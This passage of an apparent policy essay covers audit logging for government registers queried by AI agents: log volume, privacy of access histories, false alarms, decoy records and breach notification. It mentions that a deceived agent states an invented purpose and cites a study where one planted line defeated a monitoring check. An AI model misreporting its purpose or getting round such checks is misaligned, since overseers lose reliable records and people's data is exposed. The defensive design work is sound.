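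They also assume that the program and its operator are honest, and do not cover an operator who can rewrite the records. A registry cannot assume that every office sending it requests is honest, so the outside copy of the latest hash is as important for each office's records as for the registry's own.

### Lookups that leave no entry

A log records only the queries that pass through it, so it misses anyone who reads a copy of the register, such as the copy US officials allegedly made of the Numident file. The data tracker has similar gaps. The Estonian bill requires only databases connected to X-Road to join it. In *Arvamuse avaldamine avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seaduse väljatöötamis-kavatsusele* (2025), the finance ministry's IT centre (RmIT) argued that the tracker should cover agencies' own officials as well as queries sent over X-Road. It was right, because an official who opens a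 record in the agency's own system sends no query over X-Road. The tracker would also miss an AI agent installed inside the agency that owns the register.

Plantera notes that the tracker covers only information the government holds, so private databases are outside it too. In 2024 attackers took the data of about 750,000 Estonians through a flaw in pharmacy software.

### Is the volume a problem?

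ATARC's guide estimates that 1,000 agents can generate 7.4 million authentication events a day, which suggests that logs may become unmanageable. Two of the guide's contributors repeated the figure in July in Nextgov's *Federal zero trust faces challenges with AI agents* (2026), where they wrote that their task group had "calculated" it. Neither publication gives the method.

ATARC's figure is an estimate, not a measurement, and it probably overstates what an office would see. It amounts to 7,400 events per agent per day, or one every 12 seconds day and night, which is possible for agents that never stop working. An agent that handles 150 people a day and makes ten lookups for each would produce only 1,500 events. Dividing the estimated total by ATARC's multiple of 148 gives 50,000, which would fit 1,000 employees who each log in 50 times a day.

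Even if the figure of 7.4 million records a day is right, the records would be easy to store. At 524 bytes each, they take up about 3.9 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. X-Road's servers in Estonia already log around 12 million queries a day. The Nextgov commentary's stronger point is that agencies' current systems lack the data to establish what an agent did, on whose behalf and under what authority. An agency that adds that data will still need software to read the entries, because people cannot read millions of them.

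### Sensitive logs and invented reasons

A log entry can reveal private information even if it contains no data from the record. If the log shows that a cancer clinic opened someone's file, a reader may infer a diagnosis. In the custody case, a father who can view the access history of his child's record might notice that a school or municipality in another town has started querying it, and work out where the mother has moved. The register should therefore hide such entries from anyone who is not allowed to see the address.

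Staff who read logs need narrow permissions too, and the register should log their searches. Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing identifiers in the records with codes computed using a secret key, so that an auditor can tell that two entries concern the same person without learning who it is. Full texts would go into a separate, encrypted store. They also cite a design from China's national identity system for agents that splits the information linking an agent to its owner between two public agencies. An investigator can identify the owner only by legally compelling both agencies.

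The stated-purpose field needs particular care, because a deceived agent would give the same reason as one that had not been deceived. Shah and Kathrotia have the surrounding program write every record instead of relying on the model's own account. Even that program can be fooled if it trusts the wrong text. In one study they cite, a single planted line that misstated its own source defeated a simple check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged.

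An office may still want to keep the model's explanation, which can help a developer find a fault. The office should store this explanation separately and label it as the model's own account. In a dispute, the office should rely on the records of the case number, the official who opened the case and the text the agent received.

### False alarms and who hears about the real ones

Software can search the entries for unusual patterns, but when offences are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose an office's agents make 10,000 lookups a day and five of them are wrongful. A detector that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest raises about 104 alarms, 100 of them false. At five minutes each, checking one day's alarms takes almost nine hours. After a few weeks, the person checking would probably start closing alarms unread, much as the testers of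 Claude Code approved dangerous commands.

Better log entries reduce these false alarms. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a monitor that replayed old agent logs caught most attacks but flagged 29 percent of harmless runs, because the logs contained no approvals or timestamps. If every entry includes the case number, a register can apply an exact rule, such as flagging any lookup of a person who has no part in the case. If the rule wrongly flagged only one lookup in a thousand, the office would have about ten false alarms a day. The rule would miss misuse within a valid case, such as the letter to the father.

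A registry can also add records of a few invented people. No real case involves them, so almost any lookup of their records deserves attention. This works well for detecting a program that copies the register in bulk, but does little to catch someone who wants one particular woman's address.

The response to an alarm should depend on how strongly it indicates misuse. If an agent looks up an invented person, the system can stop its run at once, because this delays only one case. If an agent makes an unusual number of lookups on a Monday morning, a person should review the alarm first, since blocking the whole account might leave hundreds of families waiting.

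Alarms should go to both the responsible official and someone outside the office's chain of command, because the official may be the one misusing the agent. They should also go to the organisation that runs the agent, which can stop other copies of it. Outside organisations need a way to raise an alarm too. OpenAI's late warning about the Medicare portal sat in an inbox that staff checked once a day, so a registry should publish a contact that someone monitors at night and at weekends.

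Under EU data protection law, an organisation must report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, it must also tell them without undue delay. Estonia's bill allows an exception for criminal investigations, in which people learn of a lookup only after the proceedings end. That is reasonable when the police have looked up a suspect, but the same delay would be dangerous for the mother, who may need to leave her home. The office should call her on the day it finds the letter, without waiting to learn which step in its software failed.
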